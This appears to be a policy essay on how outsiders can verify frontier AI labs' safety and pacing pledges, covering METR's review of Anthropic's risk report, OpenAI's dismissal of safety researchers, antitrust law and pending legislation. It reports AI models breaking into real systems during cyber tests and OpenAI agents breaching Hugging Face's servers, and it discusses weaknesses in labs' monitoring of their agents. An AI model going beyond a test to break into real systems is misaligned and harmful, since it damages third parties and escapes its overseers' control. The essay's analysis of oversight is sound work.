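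Government institutes mostly check labs by testing their models. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute had already published an account of the incident in August. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by CSIS, a Washington research centre. Such tests reveal little about how a lab trained a model or how its own staff use it.

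| Monitor | What it can see | Who pays | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired auditor | Whatever the contract covers | The lab | Whatever the contract allows; the accord requires only a report to a board committee |
| Embedded evaluator (METR at Anthropic) | Internal systems, data and staff | Mostly donors | Its conclusions, without confidential evidence that Anthropic removes |
| Government institute (Britain's) | Models, sometimes without safeguards | Taxpayers | Its own findings |

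METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier lab employees, though it makes heavy use of free access to the labs' models. It can afford to refuse the money, since METR's *Updates* list about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months of 2026. A commercial auditor, by contrast, has to worry that a dissatisfied client will choose another firm next year.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent enough. METR itself reports that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

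METR's record partly resolves the doubt about its independence. In May 2026 it published its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk. But the concern about METR's authority remains, because only a law or a binding contract could stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement.

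### What METR could and couldn't establish

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of 15 July, including some it hadn't released. In one chapter, Anthropic argues that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. The argument relies on the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they conceal, that the faults Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that severe faults it hasn't noticed are very unlikely.

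On 20 October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm, not because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

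Readers of the public report couldn't have learned this last point. But Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether its argument was coherent, but not search the company's records for incidents missing from it. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review. It removed nothing, and METR changed only minor wording and methodological details in response to Anthropic's comments.

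A second METR team had much better access. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and examined data on computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

This team could compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. Anthropic had publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*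 (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. It had some reason for caution, since METR had reported two security incidents that year, though METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. METR could at least disclose the redactions and describe which of its conclusions depended on them.

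A pledge among rivals needs a monitor with access to internal information from all of them. METR has tried this once, in a one-month pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The four companies let METR test their internal models and read the models' reasoning. They approved which non-public evidence METR could publish but had no control over METR's conclusions.

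### Employees as monitors

Employees may notice things an outsider wouldn't think to ask about, but their employer can dismiss them. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later identified as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The company later called this a breach of trust and denied that it had dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

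The researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter on 8 October. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to Korbak, the stated reason for his firing was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate how its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored, and according to the letter he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

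OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true if the researchers, acting in good faith, shared something that company rules didn't allow. OpenAI kept working with METR. On 22 October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and had found new weaknesses.

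The dismissals could still weaken outside monitoring. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. An evaluator learns much less if the employees it interviews think they might be fired for a frank answer. A lab and its evaluator could reduce this fear by agreeing in writing, before the work starts, on what employees may tell the evaluator.

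Existing law gives such employees only partial protection. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, forbids a lab to retaliate against staff responsible for managing the gravest risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but doesn't mention reports to outside evaluators. CSIS notes that New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

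### Checking a promise to slow down

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pacing. What they could verify depends on what the labs promise to limit.

| What the pledge limits | Who could check it | Detection lag | How a lab could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | Anyone | None | Keep its best model for its own staff |
| Computing power | Evaluators; outsiders could estimate totals from data centres | No published figure | Get more out of the same chips |
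| Training runs | Evaluators and employees | Possibly until release | Divide one large run into several small ones |
| Use of AI in research | Evaluators and employees | About 16 weeks in Anthropic's case | Dispute the measurement |

The 16 weeks run from 15 July, the date the risk report describes, to 5 November, when METR published its review of Anthropic's automated research. A lab that had moved at twice the agreed pace over that period would have gained a lead over its rivals equal to 16 weeks of progress at the agreed pace. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden progress, it would keep that lead even after the rivals found out. An evaluator based at the lab all year could warn the other signatories sooner, but only if the lab had agreed to allow this.

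Even with good access, it is hard to measure how fast a developer is improving its models. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies on an index that combines the models' scores on many tests. The index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4.

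If the labs had promised to go no faster than 1.5 times the earlier pace, METR's main estimate would put Anthropic in breach, but Anthropic could cite several of the alternative figures in its defence. If the limit covered only the acceleration caused by AI, the parties would also have to agree on what share of the acceleration that was. METR guesses about 80 per cent but calls this very uncertain.

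A numerical cap on computing power or a minimum number of weeks before release would be cruder, but a dispute over whether a lab waited eight weeks is much easier to settle than one over whether it progressed too fast.

A monitor also depends on what the lab knows about itself. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of records, which staff discovered in August while assembling material for METR. These records included a fourth incident, from January. The company had taken about seven months to notice it, and did so partly because an outsider had asked for the material. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

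### Making a breach expensive

Some existing laws could penalise a lab for breaking a safety promise, though legislators didn't write them with such promises in mind.

| Penalty | Does it exist? | What would trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Action by a consumer regulator | Yes | A deceptive statement about what the lab does |
| Lawsuit by investors | Yes, for listed companies | A false statement that matters to investors |
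| Cancellation or damages under a customer's contract | Only if the contract includes the promise | Breach of that term |
| Loss of money deposited in advance | Proposal | A breach that the signatories defined beforehand |

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and it has done so against companies that broke their own privacy policies. A lab that claimed to have run safety tests it had skipped would be taking a similar risk. But the law on deception does not punish a lab for publicly withdrawing a promise, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause, because doing so deceives nobody.

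Listed companies such as Alphabet and Meta also owe investors accurate information, and Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). American law protects many statements about future plans if they come with suitable warnings, so investors could sue more easily over a false claim about past testing than over an abandoned promise. Any damages would go to shareholders, who may have profited from the breach, rather than to the public or the rivals that kept the pledge.

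A large customer could protect itself better by writing the lab's promise into their contract. A bank might require a lab to follow its own published safety framework and reserve the right to cancel if the lab didn't. But this works only if the customer can find out about a breach and has another supplier. Desai wants audit reports to state which safeguards the auditor examined and which it left out, so that buyers can judge what they are relying on.

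Labs could also set their own penalty, as Brown and Warren did in the People's Pledge. Each lab would deposit money with a neutral party and lose it after a defined breach. To deter cheating, the deposit multiplied by the chance of discovery has to exceed what the lab would gain. If skipping a safeguard were worth $1 billion and rivals had a 25 per cent chance of finding out, the deposit would have to exceed $4 billion. If an embedded evaluator raised that chance to 80 per cent, anything more than $1.25 billion would be enough.

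The forfeited money shouldn't go to the rivals or the monitor, because either would then gain from a false accusation. The forfeiture may also be hard to enforce, because American courts generally won't uphold a penalty in a private contract if it is far larger than a reasonable estimate of the harm, and the harm from a skipped safety test is very hard to estimate. A deposit required by statute would avoid that problem.

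### Would a slowdown agreement be legal?

Competition law could stop the labs from making such a deal. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support.

The main American antitrust statute, the Sherman Act, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as illegal without weighing their benefits, such as those that fix prices or restrict output. A deal among labs to train fewer models or release them more slowly could look like a restriction of output.

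A pledge among labs may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a rule of the National Society of Professional Engineers that barred members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The justices rejected this defence, holding that whether competition was good for the public was a question for Congress.

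The EU's founding treaty forbids agreements that limit "technical development", unless they meet strict conditions. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI labs could reply that their pledge would make room for safety improvements, whereas the carmakers held one back. But the case shows that rivals can break the law by agreeing on how far to develop a technology, even if they never discuss prices.

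To use the treaty's exception, the labs would have to show that their deal improved products or promoted technical progress, gave consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposed only necessary restrictions and left real competition in place. A temporary limit on the riskiest training runs might qualify, but a general agreement to slow development probably wouldn't.

Governments could remove much of the antitrust risk. Congress could exempt agreements on AI safety from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already allows the US government to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust suits, though using a national defence law to slow an industry would be a stretch. A government could also impose the speed limit itself, so that the labs wouldn't need to make an agreement with each other.

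Others argue that the labs need no exemption from competition law for most of what they want to do, because the law permits safety standards. Companies routinely agree on technical standards, and courts usually weigh the benefits of those standards against the harm to competition. A standard is less likely to be found unlawful if outsiders can help write it, it rests on technical evidence, and companies remain free to compete in other ways.

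This argument is persuasive for common tests but weaker for pacing. Labs that agree not to release a model until it has passed certain tests are setting a safety standard, even though it causes delay. An agreement not to release any model before June is much harder to defend, because it would hold back even a model that was safe in March. The labs could therefore probably agree to whatever delay their tests required, but not to any delay beyond that.

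Checking a deal creates another problem, because rivals who exchange their training schedules can use them to coordinate on other matters. A shared evaluator could instead collect the schedules and tell the signatories only whether each lab had kept to the limit. This would also address Anthropic's concern that details of its research could help its competitors move faster. But the signatories would see no evidence, so they would have to trust the evaluator even more than METR's readers have to trust METR.

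### From promises to statutes

Some of what the labs promised in Seoul is now law. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals, including six American state bills, and found that all nine expect developers to adopt a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess risks and reduce them.

Under SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, the largest AI developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They may not make materially false statements about their compliance, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. That is a small sum for a frontier lab, but the state can sue without proving that anybody lost money.

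Lawmakers have been less willing to require outside checks. California's legislators added a requirement for third-party evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it, so developers need only disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. New York's legislators also removed such a requirement from the RAISE Act. Illinois kept one in S.B. 315, which it approved in 2026. None of the newer bills includes the provision for shutting models down completely that was in an earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed.

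Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe that new laws increasingly use the companies' own frameworks to hold them to account. That gives companies another reason to promise little. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, criticised Anthropic for creating a "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Calvin's complaint is that the compliance framework is weaker and contains nothing binding about AI systems the company uses internally. Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

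The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still binds it. Unlike a pledge, the Act applies to every developer that offers a covered model in the EU, including Chinese companies.

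The American state laws are less secure. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A federal bill drafted by Anthropic, which leaked in 2026, would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing.

By 4 December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in what else they would do:

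- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers obtain approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that affect third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

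The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the speed limit that the labs can't safely agree on among themselves, and its evaluators would have the legal authority that METR lacks. But it has only one Republican backer. Even if Congress passed it at once, most of its measures wouldn't start before mid-2028.
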